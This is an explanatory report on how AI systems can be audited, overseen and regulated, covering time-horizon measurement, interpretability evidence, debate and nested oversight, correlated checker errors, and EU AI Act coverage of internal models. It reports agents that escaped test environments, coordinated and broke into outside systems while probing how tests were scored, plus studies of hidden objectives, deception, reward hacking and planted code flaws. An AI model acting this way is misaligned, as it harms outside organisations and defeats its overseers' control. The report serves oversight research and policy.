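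Longer tasks fix this problem for a while, but preparing them takes a lot of skilled work. If METR wanted three experts to attempt each of 100 forty-hour tasks, it would need 12,000 hours of work, or about six years for one person. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would grow roughly tenfold in a year, so a test that takes six months to prepare has to suit models with about three times today's horizon.

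Outside researchers have found the trend more reliable than the individual numbers. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, accounts for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon measured at 27 hours could really be about 12 or 62.

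A tenfold increase in time horizon also does not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for the systems than tasks that take two minutes, but difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. Progressing from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than progressing from 30 minutes to five hours. To set a limit in hours, a regulator would have to know what a model with that horizon can do, which cannot be determined from the number alone.

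Models still do worse at research tasks that require judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score. Experts have to grade much of this work by hand, so measuring how fast these abilities are growing is especially expensive.

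### How much access the evidence requires

The developer can inspect a model far more closely than anyone outside the company, which is the source of the audit gap. To compare the access that rules presume with the access that outsiders have, Seth and Sankarapu use five levels:

| Level | What the checker can examine |
|---|---|
| Behavioural | The model's outputs, through its normal interface |
| Outside-the-box | Documents as well, such as descriptions of its design and training data |
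| Grey-box | Some of its internal workings, usually under a confidentiality agreement or on a secure computer |
| White-box | All its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its training data and the training process |
| State-embedded | Whatever a government body can obtain with its legal powers |

They applied this scale to 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks. For each, they compared the access needed to produce the evidence it accepted with the access outside evaluators routinely received under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. They rated it green if evaluators already had enough access, amber if better access arrangements could close the gap, and red if the necessary access was not available at scale.

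None of the 21 was rated fully green. Sixteen were amber, including Article 55 and the EU code of practice. Three were red: SB 53, the vetoed SB 1047 and the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A United Nations resolution received no rating. Singapore's guidance and its AI Verify testing toolkit did best, with a rating between green and amber. The toolkit mostly measures properties such as bias and robustness, which outsiders can check by running the same tests.

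The ratings depend heavily on judgment. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that they had to decide what access a checker should be expected to get, and that they compared only four of the 21 ratings with the original legal texts. When they changed the five most debatable amber ratings, the overall finding still held.

Some of Seth and Sankarapu's ratings are still hard to defend. Their table rates Article 55 amber and SB 53 red, although it lists both as presuming behavioural tests and documents. They rate SB 53 red because such evidence cannot show that a model has no hidden objectives, but the evidence under Article 55 has the same limitation. SB 53 also doesn't ask developers to prove that a model has no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu infer that a report on catastrophic risk means little without that proof. The table also rates a United Arab Emirates strategy document amber without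 listing an access level for it.

Their argument about types of claim is more convincing than the count of colours. They use behavioural tests for narrow properties such as bias, and accept them as proof that a model has a particular ability. As with hidden objectives, they do not accept these tests as proof that a model will not deceive people, because a model that conceals the problem during testing still passes.

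Seth and Sankarapu therefore want lawmakers to treat these claims separately and specify what each kind of evidence can establish. If a law requires a provider to show that its model is honest, the provider could submit a 99% score on an honesty test, and a regulator might accept it as proof. A more careful law would require the score, describe it as a result on that test, and require other evidence before anyone relies on the model to be honest elsewhere.

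One objection is that safety regulators rarely get certainty, and those who oversee aircraft and medical devices already make decisions based on probabilities. Regulators can accept a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Seth and Sankarapu agree that this works for narrow claims, but they reply that engineers know much more about how aircraft fail than about how AI systems fail, and that physics limits the conditions an aircraft will meet. Their reply applies best to a general chatbot. A model that only reads chest X-rays from one type of machine works in much narrower conditions, so tests can support a stronger claim about it.

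### Evidence from inside the model

If two models can give the same answers for different reasons, a checker could try to tell them apart by examining their internal computations. The study of these computations is called interpretability. Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary trial in which a provider makes a specific claim about its model, for example that it reliably refuses detailed requests for help making biological weapons. The provider would support the claim with ordinary refusal tests and three kinds of evidence about the model's internal computations.

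- A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes while handling a request. The provider would use one to show that the model internally distinguishes requests for weapons help from other requests.
- Activation patching replaces some of those numbers with numbers from a different request. If the model then stops refusing, the part that changed probably helps cause the refusal.
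- A comparison of the model before and after safety training can show whether that training produced the relevant internal pattern.

An outside checker would repeat the analysis on secure hardware that keeps the weights hidden and publish the outcome even if the provider's results did not hold up. An independent body would set minimum standards in advance. For instance, the probe would have to score a randomly chosen dangerous request higher than a randomly chosen harmless one at least 95% of the time.

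There is some evidence that tests can detect deception. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes caught 95–99% of a model's deceptive responses, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. That accuracy would be impressive in a laboratory test with many deceptive responses, but less useful where deception is rare. If 100 out of 100,000 responses were deceptive, a probe that caught 97 of them would also flag about 1,000 honest ones. People would still have to sort through all the flagged responses to find the roughly 9% that were deceptive.

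In one experiment, several teams tried to find a hidden objective that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Teams with interpretability tools did much better than a team without access to the training data, but the difference in data could explain part of their success. The teams were also examining a model that did have a hidden objective, whereas a checker who finds nothing in a commercial model may have missed one.

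Seth and Sankarapu do not consider interpretability mature enough to replace behavioural tests. Models store many concepts in the same components, so a probe can detect a pattern that has little to do with why the model acts as it does. Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for separating those concepts, have done worse than simple probes on some practical tasks. A provider could also train a model to satisfy the probe without making it safer. Using three kinds of evidence makes this harder but not impossible.

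Model size is another obstacle. Seth and Sankarapu think checkers could now run probes and some patching on secure hardware for models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters (weights). They describe full patching on models with more than 405 billion as aspirational. The models that most concern regulators are therefore the hardest to check this way. If the trial fails, Seth and Sankarapu want governments to demand less ambitious safety claims, which would at least stop companies from presenting weak evidence as proof.

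### How outsiders get access

Developers are reluctant to hand over a model's weights, because anyone who copied them could run the model. Structured access is a compromise in which the checker sees more than the public does, but only under a contract and often on computers the developer controls. For example, a checker could submit a program that measures activations and receive the results without being able to download the model.

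Most outside evaluation still examines what models do. Seth and Sankarapu report that Britain's AI Security Institute tested more than 30 leading models in 2024 and 2025, with deeper access to some. METR usually tested behaviour under confidentiality agreements. These arrangements were voluntary, so a developer could refuse access or allow only the tests it expected to pass.

METR got unusually deep access to Anthropic in October 2026 to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Newsroom America reported that METR concluded AI might be doubling the pace of progress there. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published report. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.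 Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster.

The agreement let METR disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. This was much better than silent censorship, since readers knew which conclusions they had to take on trust. But readers could not judge the evidence for themselves, and METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so another expert with the same documents might have reached a different figure. Anthropic could have this tested without making the documents public by giving the same access to a second evaluator who works separately from METR.

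Auditors with access also need a way to measure risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, a personal essay by a METR employee, warns against expecting outsiders to "verify" safety before anyone has settled how to measure the risk of losing control of AI. Companies publish scores on tests of whether models follow human intentions, but it is hard to tell whether training only taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra also observes that companies rarely make standardised claims that someone else could prove wrong. An auditor could check a claim that an agent tried to bypass its permissions in fewer than one in 10,000 logged tasks by counting the attempts in a random sample of the logs. But if the company claims only that its agent is "well aligned", even an auditor with every file will not know what would count as evidence against the claim.

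## Can AI systems do the checking that people cannot?

If a company has too few experts to check its AI agents' work, it could use another AI system to do so. AI models already grade test answers, filter training data and monitor other models in use. Scalable oversight refers to methods for weaker overseers, human or AI, to supervise a more capable system.

A weaker overseer may be able to check a stronger system's work if someone makes the job easier. An accountant who could never check a 10,000-line financial model in an afternoon can check one formula if another system points to it and explains what is wrong. That system might be mistaken, so the model's author should be able to reply. Splitting the work into small parts, criticising it and arguing over it can each turn a question the overseer can't answer into one they can.

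### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems to argue against each other:

1. Two systems receive the same question.
2. Each gives an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
5. One system's win is the other's loss, so training rewards each for exposing the other's mistakes.

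In one example, someone asks two AI systems where to go on holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveller then has to judge only a claim about passports, rather than compare every destination in the world.

Debate can reduce a very large question to one small enough for a judge to check. Suppose a system states how many prime numbers there are below a million, and how many are in each half of that range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent says which. The first system then has to split that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge can check whether it is prime. A judge with limited time can directly check answers to problems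 in the complexity class NP. With perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that researchers believe is much larger.

All of this depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. That is true in the prime number example, because any false total leaves an error for the opponent to find. It may not be true of an argument about economic policy, where rebutting a one-sentence misleading claim can take ten pages. Irving and colleagues treat this as a question for experiments. In their small test, the judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from only six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing systems chose the pixels, but the systems could not lie about a pixel's colour.

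### Debates with human and AI judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on 507 people and several AI models. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of two-answer questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. Among people who judged alone, 41.3% were right before the debate and 57.6% were right afterwards. The first figure was low partly because about half of the people began with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer.

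An overseer who answers yes-or-no questions correctly 57.6% of the time is still of little use. Groups did better. Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when several people read a debate and then voted independently, with confident votes given more weight. Discussing the question after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

Debate was less reliable with AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

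*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for why a critic helps in some cases and not others. The experiments used programming problems and logic puzzles, where the researchers could check who was right. One model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged. The critic helped in three of five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tested the critic's objections for itself. In one of the failed pairings, adding a critic made the judge less careful. The judge did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic but in only 16–31% with one. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but before relying on a critic, a company could measure whether the critic recognises wrong answers better than the judge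 and whether the judge still does its own checking.

An AI judge may also become less reliable during training. If developers train a model to produce answers the judge approves, the model can learn which wrong answers the judge accepts, a problem called reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the answers got worse. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one. The researchers had to limit the length of the critiques because the judge favoured long ones, which let the critic win almost every time.

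Both experiments used problems with known answers. Nobody has shown that the same methods work for a corporate strategy or a research plan, where they would be most useful.

### When the judge already trusts the system

Many debate experiments make each side right half the time, so the judge gains nothing by always trusting the same debater. A real overseer usually knows what the system recommends and that its recommendations are mostly right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this situation in *Confirmation bias* by giving 192 people hard questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. An AI model was right on 75% of the questions. People who could question the model at length were right on 71%, so they would have done better by accepting its answers.

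Some participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate on questions the model got wrong, which are the errors an overseer needs to catch, but did not significantly improve their overall accuracy. In a second study, people researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

However, an earlier study found that people with AI help did better than people alone or AI alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and concluded that the people probably did well partly because they knew things the model didn't. That advantage shrinks as models learn more.

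The models in these studies were old, and people had only a few minutes per question. A professional judge with training and more time might do better. Hiding the system's preferred answer until the judge has read both sides would also reduce the bias, although an overseer can often guess which answer it is.

### Nested oversight and the Elo formula

A person may be able to supervise a slightly stronger AI system, which could then help supervise one that is slightly stronger still. This is called nested oversight. Developers would check each model before trusting it to check the next, and every step has to succeed.

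Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often this would work. They used Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare strength. If the weaker player's rating is E_w and the stronger player's is E_s, the weaker one's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_s − E_w)/400))

At a gap of 400 points, this is 1/(1 + 10), or 9.1%. At a gap of 200 it is 24%.

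Each AI model had a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots. It also had two ratings for each of four games, one as the overseer and one as the opponent trying to defeat oversight. The researchers fitted lines showing how the game ratings changed with the general rating, and used them to estimate how often nested oversight would succeed against an opponent whose general rating was 400 points above the first overseer's.

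| Game | The overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters hardly change | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As villagers, find the secret killer in the group | Both sides improve, villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a harmful flaw hidden in a program | Both sides improve, saboteurs faster | 10.0% |
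| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | Monitors improve, the escaping AI hardly changes | 9.4% |

The results differ from 9.1% because a 400-point gap in general ability does not produce a 400-point gap in every game. A debater gains little from being much more capable than the judge, since the opposing debater is equally capable. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the saboteur more than the overseer. More capable saboteurs were more likely to write a flaw that worked, but they were no better at hiding their flaws.

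Debate's figure of 51.7% also looks better than it is, because a judge who tosses a coin wins half the time. The result is less than two percentage points better than chance, whereas in the other games a player who acts at random almost never wins.

Adding steps to nested oversight helps when catching a fault is easier than hiding one from an equally capable overseer, but can otherwise make oversight less reliable. Suppose the ordinary Elo formula applies and developers replace one step of 400 points with two steps of 200. The single step succeeds 9.1% of the time. Each smaller step succeeds 24% of the time, so both succeed only 5.8% of the time. Now suppose the game favours the overseer, so that an overseer plays as if its rating were 400 points higher. The single step then succeeds 50% of the time. Each smaller step succeeds 76% of the time, so both succeed 58% of the time.

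Each time developers repeat the process, the chance that oversight has worked every time falls, even if its success rate is high. If oversight works 90% of the time for each new generation of models, that chance falls below half by the seventh generation. At 99%, this takes 69 generations.

### What a regulator can learn from games

The four success rates are much less certain than their decimals suggest. Engels and colleagues ran only single contests and calculated the results for whole chains of oversight from them. They also assumed that a failure at one step does not make failure at the next more likely. The general ratings of the models they tested spanned 274 points, from 1103 to 1377, so no two models were 400 points apart. All the models date from early 2025 or before.

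The games are also simpler than real work. The programs with hidden flaws were short, and people could often spot the flaws easily. The models tried to deceive their overseers because the researchers told them to. In Wargames, another AI model narrated the story and decided whether the AI had escaped, so the result depended on an AI's judgment.

A regulator should therefore not read the table as a 90% chance that people will lose control of a real system. Games with known answers can still show that a checker is bad. If a checker misses most of the flaws that testers put into short programs, a regulator has no reason to trust it with long ones. Games can also show which of two checkers is better, and whether a checker is falling behind as the systems it checks improve.

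Success in a game is weaker evidence, because a checker that finds 99% of hidden flaws in code may be useless for judging whether a thirty-year electricity plan is sensible. No one can build a test of such plans with known correct answers.

### When the checker makes the same mistake

An AI checker adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the system it checks. Catalini and colleagues call AI-led verification an illusion for this reason. In their model, cheap AI checking increases the amount of work that counts as verified, so a company's records look better even as hidden errors build up. The company may then use its AI agents more widely than it would without the checker.

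How serious this is depends on how much the errors overlap. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If one accepts a share p₁ of false claims and the other a share p₂, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the models accept 10% and 5% of false claims and their errors are unrelated, both accept only 0.5%. If the better model's errors are all ones the other also makes, both accept 5%.

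Gorbett and colleagues measured ρ for 15 openly available models. By one method of reading the models' internal activations, ρ averaged 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. At 0.26, the two models in the example would both accept 2.2% of false claims. The checker misses 5% of all false claims, but it would miss 22% of those the other model accepts. The 22% figure matters more because the checker is there to catch the other model's errors.

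The checker would still catch 78% of them, so Catalini and colleagues' objection doesn't justify doing without an AI checker, though it is a reason to distrust the checker's advertised accuracy. The objection may get stronger, because *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities grow. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

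Buying the checker from another company is therefore sensible but does not solve the problem. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation but barely changed how often both accepted a false claim. The rate fell from 9.8% to 8.9% by one method and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% by another. Each model's accuracy mattered at least as much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and a different kind of AI judge, designed for making decisions, also tended to err in the same places.

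A tester can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. If two models both accept that 61 is larger than 72 and that 61 is smaller than 72, both must be wrong about one of those claims. Suppose a tester asks about 100 such pairs and both models accept the false claim in ten of them. If both also accept the true claim in six of those ten, the test reveals six shared errors. It misses the other four because at least one model rejected the true claim, so the models don't share a contradiction. The test works worst on the most consistent models, which companies would most like to use, because they contradict themselves least often.

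### A guarantee that depends on noticing harm

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) presents a method that limits how often an agent does harm, even if its overseers are weaker than it is.

At each step, the agent proposes several actions and scores how useful each would be. One option is always a safe fallback, such as doing nothing. Several weaker overseers also score every action. The more an action's scores differ from the fallback's, the larger its penalty. The system then chooses the action with the highest value of

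usefulness − λ × penalty

where λ sets how cautious the system is. After each action, someone records whether it did harm. Harm raises λ and a harmless action lowers it slightly. In one experiment with a target of 5% harmful actions, each harmful action raised λ by 0.285 and each harmless one lowered it by 0.015. It therefore took 19 harmless actions to cancel the effect of one harmful action. If harm is more frequent than that, λ keeps rising until the system chooses only the fallback.

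Overman and Bayati prove that the average rate of harm will approach the target or fall below it, whatever situations the agent meets. They tested the method on 300 programming tasks, with an agent that had secret instructions to put a security flaw in about half of its most thorough solutions:

| | Solutions with a planted flaw | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the safe, minimal solution | 0% | 12.0% |
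| Calibrated oversight with a 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method met its target almost exactly, but it solved only slightly more tasks than the safe fallback did. Better overseers would let the agent do more, but the guarantee holds without them as long as the overseers score every action other than the fallback at least a little differently from it, because the system can then always become cautious enough to stop the harm.

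The guarantee instead depends on someone noticing harm after it happens. The researchers could do that because they had requested the flaws themselves. If a hospital used the method and discovered only half of the harmful treatments, it could appear to meet a 5% target while 10% of treatments did harm. Undiscovered harm does not cancel out the way random recording errors tend to. Delays in noticing harm are less of a problem if they have a known limit.

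The method also requires that a harmless fallback always be available. A programming agent can leave the code alone, but a doctor may have no harmless option for a patient who is bleeding. The guarantee covers an average over many actions, and Overman and Bayati acknowledge that it is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, since λ rises only after the damage is done. The method suits work where failures are frequent, small and visible.

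### What a regulator could require of an AI checker

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to summarize 100,000 loan applications a year and wants to rely on an AI checker to find the false summaries. A regulator could start by asking who chose and tested the checker. If the company that built the summarizing system did both, it has a commercial reason to prefer a lenient checker, and the two models are more likely to share errors. Someone independent of the developer should at least run the tests, as METR did with OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents.

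The tester would then plant known faults and measure how many the checker finds. This is easier than planting errors for human overseers, because an AI checker can check thousands of cases in a day. The faults should include real mistakes that the first system has made, since a general test would understate how many of those mistakes the checker misses. The tester would also need to measure false alarms and repeat the tests whenever either model changes. If the checker relies on a critic, the test should also cover Elasky and colleagues' two conditions.

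Say that 2% of the bank's summaries are false. The checker finds 78% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the accurate ones.

| | False summaries | Accurate summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the checker | 1,560 | 1,960 |
| Accepted by the checker | 440 | 96,040 |

People would have to decide 3,520 disputed cases instead of reading all 100,000. More than half of the flags are false alarms, so automatically rejecting everything the checker flags would be unfair to many applicants. Accepting the first system's answer whenever the two disagree would make the checker pointless. Carro and colleagues' results suggest giving each reviewer the arguments on both sides and, for important cases, having several reviewers vote separately. The reviewers would also need the original application so they could check the arguments against evidence such as the applicant's payslip.

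The 440 false summaries that both systems accept would never reach a reviewer. To find out how common such errors are, the bank would also need people to check a random sample of the accepted summaries. Careful reviewers should expect to find four or five errors in a sample of 1,000. If they found 30, the checker would be much worse than it had appeared in testing.

A stricter regulator could give no weight to persuasion. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a procedure in which a person accepts an AI system's claim only if it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of letting a false claim through. If that chance is one half and the checks are independent, a false claim passes ten of them less than 0.1% of the time. The bank could similarly check a claim about an applicant's income against payslips, tax records and bank statements, although these checks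 might not be independent, because a forged payslip could agree with another forged document. The bank would struggle to find such checks for the claim that the applicant is likely to repay the loan.

For a claim like that, the regulator could treat the checker's verdict only as a reason to look more closely at an application. An approval would not count as verification until the bank had enough repayment records to measure how often such approvals were wrong.

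## Do the rules reach AI systems used or tested inside the companies that build them?

Product safety law usually applies when a company starts selling a product. A toaster that never leaves the factory cannot harm a customer, so an authority that inspects toasters before sale protects almost everyone at risk. Most duties under the AI Act likewise begin when a company places an AI system or model on the EU market, or puts a system into service, which means supplying it for its first real use.

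Releasing a model also exposes it to outside scrutiny. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that once a model is public, users report problems, researchers test it and competitors examine it. A model used only by employees produces none of this outside evidence, and a regulator may not know it exists.

An AI model can do harm even when it is used only inside the company that built it. Employees may use a version that complies with any request, and may let it change the company's code or start training runs, which a customer's chatbot cannot do. The model may also help to build its successor, so its mistakes can end up in products that people buy. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI was writing about 90% of the company's code.

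Internal models are often the strongest. *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a legal commentary (Pistillo, 2025), reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. It also cites METR's estimate that in early 2026 the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. At the pace METR measured later that year, the length of the tasks that models can complete grows by almost half in two months.

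### What the AI Act exempts

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a system or model reaches the market or goes into service.

Article 2(6) exempts a small model that a laboratory trains only to study how neural networks store facts, even while researchers are using it. If a company trains a chatbot and later sells it, Article 2(8) exempts the work before the sale, but the Act applies to the chatbot once it is on sale.

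The exemption in Article 2(8) has two limits. Companies must still obey other EU law during exempt work, and the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* describes this as temporary testing outside the laboratory, with human participants and prior approval from the authorities.

The main limit on Article 2(6) is that it exempts only systems whose "sole" purpose is scientific research and development. A company cannot rely on it for a general assistant that speeds up research but also drafts contracts. Recital 25, in the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, confirms that other systems remain subject to the Act even if people use them for research.

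It is harder to classify a model that a company builds only to improve its next model. Recital 25 contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research, but the Act defines neither. Pistillo suggests borrowing from REACH, the EU's chemicals law. REACH treats work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year as scientific research, and scaling up production as product research. By analogy, a deliberately flawed model that researchers train to study deception would count as scientific research, while a model that finds ways to use the company's chips more efficiently would not.

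Pistillo acknowledges that the analogy has problems. The Large Hadron Collider is a very large project but still scientific research, and the GDPR counts some privately funded, applied research as scientific. Purpose can also be unclear. If a model produces a better method for training neural networks, the company might publish the method and later use it in a new chatbot.

### Whether internal use counts

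Pistillo calls it an open question whether the Act covers internal models, but concludes that it probably covers most internal use in the EU. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". A company that builds an agent and gives it to its engineers in Paris appears to meet that definition.

The Act also covers foreign companies if people in the EU use their systems' output. It might therefore apply to an agent that runs in California and sends its research to the company's Paris office. It would not apply on this basis if the agent and everyone who uses its work are in California. This is a large gap, since OpenAI and Anthropic are both based there.

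Even in Paris, few duties would apply to an internal coding agent covered as a system, because it probably isn't high-risk. Article 55's duty to assess large-scale risks applies to the model inside the agent, and Article 2 covers general-purpose models only when a company places them on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, so a company can argue that its unreleased model is not yet legally a general-purpose model.

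Under Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, a model counts as being on the market if a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service. Most internal agents would meet this condition, because a model needs software and permissions before it can do much useful work.

The recital exempts purely internal processes that don't affect people's rights and aren't essential to a product or service for others. However, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, says the exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. The most capable internal models would therefore be covered.

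This is the best argument for applying the Act to them, but it depends heavily on a recital. Courts use recitals to interpret the law, but a recital cannot override an article. A company could reply that lawmakers chose to treat systems and models differently when they wrote Article 2. Pistillo answers that the result would be perverse, because the Act would cover internal systems built on narrow models while exempting those built on more capable general ones.

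"Placing on the market" could also be read broadly enough to include a company's use of a model in its own business. The Commission's guidelines give this reading some support, since they list use for internal processes as an example. But it goes beyond the ordinary meaning of the words and would remove most of the difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service. Pistillo finds the argument from Recital 97 more persuasive.

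Even if the Act applies, the AI Office may learn little about an internal model. Under the code of practice, a company submits a detailed report when it places a model on the market. For internal models, Kwon and Casper therefore expect the AI Office to receive mainly a general description of the company's safety process and reports of serious incidents. The Commission could object that the company also owes the detailed report for an internal model if Recital 97 treats that model as being on the market.

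Internal models also change more often than products do. A company that follows the code must update its report when a model's capabilities change materially, but the company decides what is material. Fifteen improvements of 5% each would roughly double a model's performance on some task, and the company might consider each one too small to report.

### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. California has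 since sued OpenAI over the attack, as the Los Angeles Times reported in November.

Anthropic disclosed similar incidents between late July and early September. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentions three organisations that a Claude model attacked, while Anthropic had disclosed four incidents by 9 September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) explains that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that the systems were real, but found no attempt by the models to hide their actions.

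According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google announced in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test. By then the incidents had added to calls for slower development, which several heads of AI companies backed.

The public learned about these break-ins largely because the companies announced them, and regulators cannot count on companies to do that. Soares reports that in May, OpenAI models left another test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software. The Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had not submitted the incident report that the AI Act required.

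### Does the exemption cover a test that goes wrong?

The agents were being tested, so Article 2(8) is the companies' most obvious defence. But the agents entered systems whose owners had not agreed to take part in the tests.

A lawyer might argue that the exemption does not apply here because it does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The agents did reach the real world, but the companies had not planned a test there. If "testing in real-world conditions" means an approved trial with human participants, it probably does not include an accidental break-in. It would be odd if the Act applied to a company that carefully arranged a trial outside the laboratory but not to one that reached outsiders by mistake.

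A better argument is that the exemption ends once a model is on the market or in service, so it would not cover tests run after the company had released the model or its employees had started using it for ordinary work. Pistillo cites Anthropic's account of giving employees several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 for provisional use while it was still training the model. A company can therefore be testing a model and using it on the same day. The Commission would need to know which version the company used in each test and what else it was doing with that version.

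The European Commission's 2025 guidelines say that a general-purpose model's life begins "at the start of the large pre-training run", as quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. Later work on the model by the same company is part of the same life and does not create a new model. The Commission told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks lasts from pre-training until the company retires the model.

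Suppose a company starts pre-training a model in January. In June, an agent in a test breaks into a hospital's records, and in September the company puts the model on sale. On the Commission's reading, the company should already have been managing the risk in June. This is sensible, because a duty that started only in September could not prevent accidents during development.

But if the accident leads the company to abandon the model in July, it will never place the model on the market. The company could then argue that its duties for the model never began. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* describes these duties as applying from the start of pre-training "once a model qualifies" as general-purpose, which doesn't settle whether they apply to a model that no one releases. Under the companies' reading, the Act might not cover a model that proved too dangerous to sell. The Commission's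 reading seems to leave little or nothing of the Article 2(8) exemption for the largest models, although the exemption would still protect work on smaller models and on ordinary AI systems.

### The Commission's first enforcement steps

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models and ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

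Its first requests for information went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was also looking into the two companies' incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had already provided documents voluntarily, but according to Constantin's summary of the report, the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission wanted more detail about the breaches and asked whether they had affected organisations based in the EU.

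On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the answers. The Commission had gone no further when Stanciuc wrote on 6 December, so it had not formally accused either company of breaking the Act.

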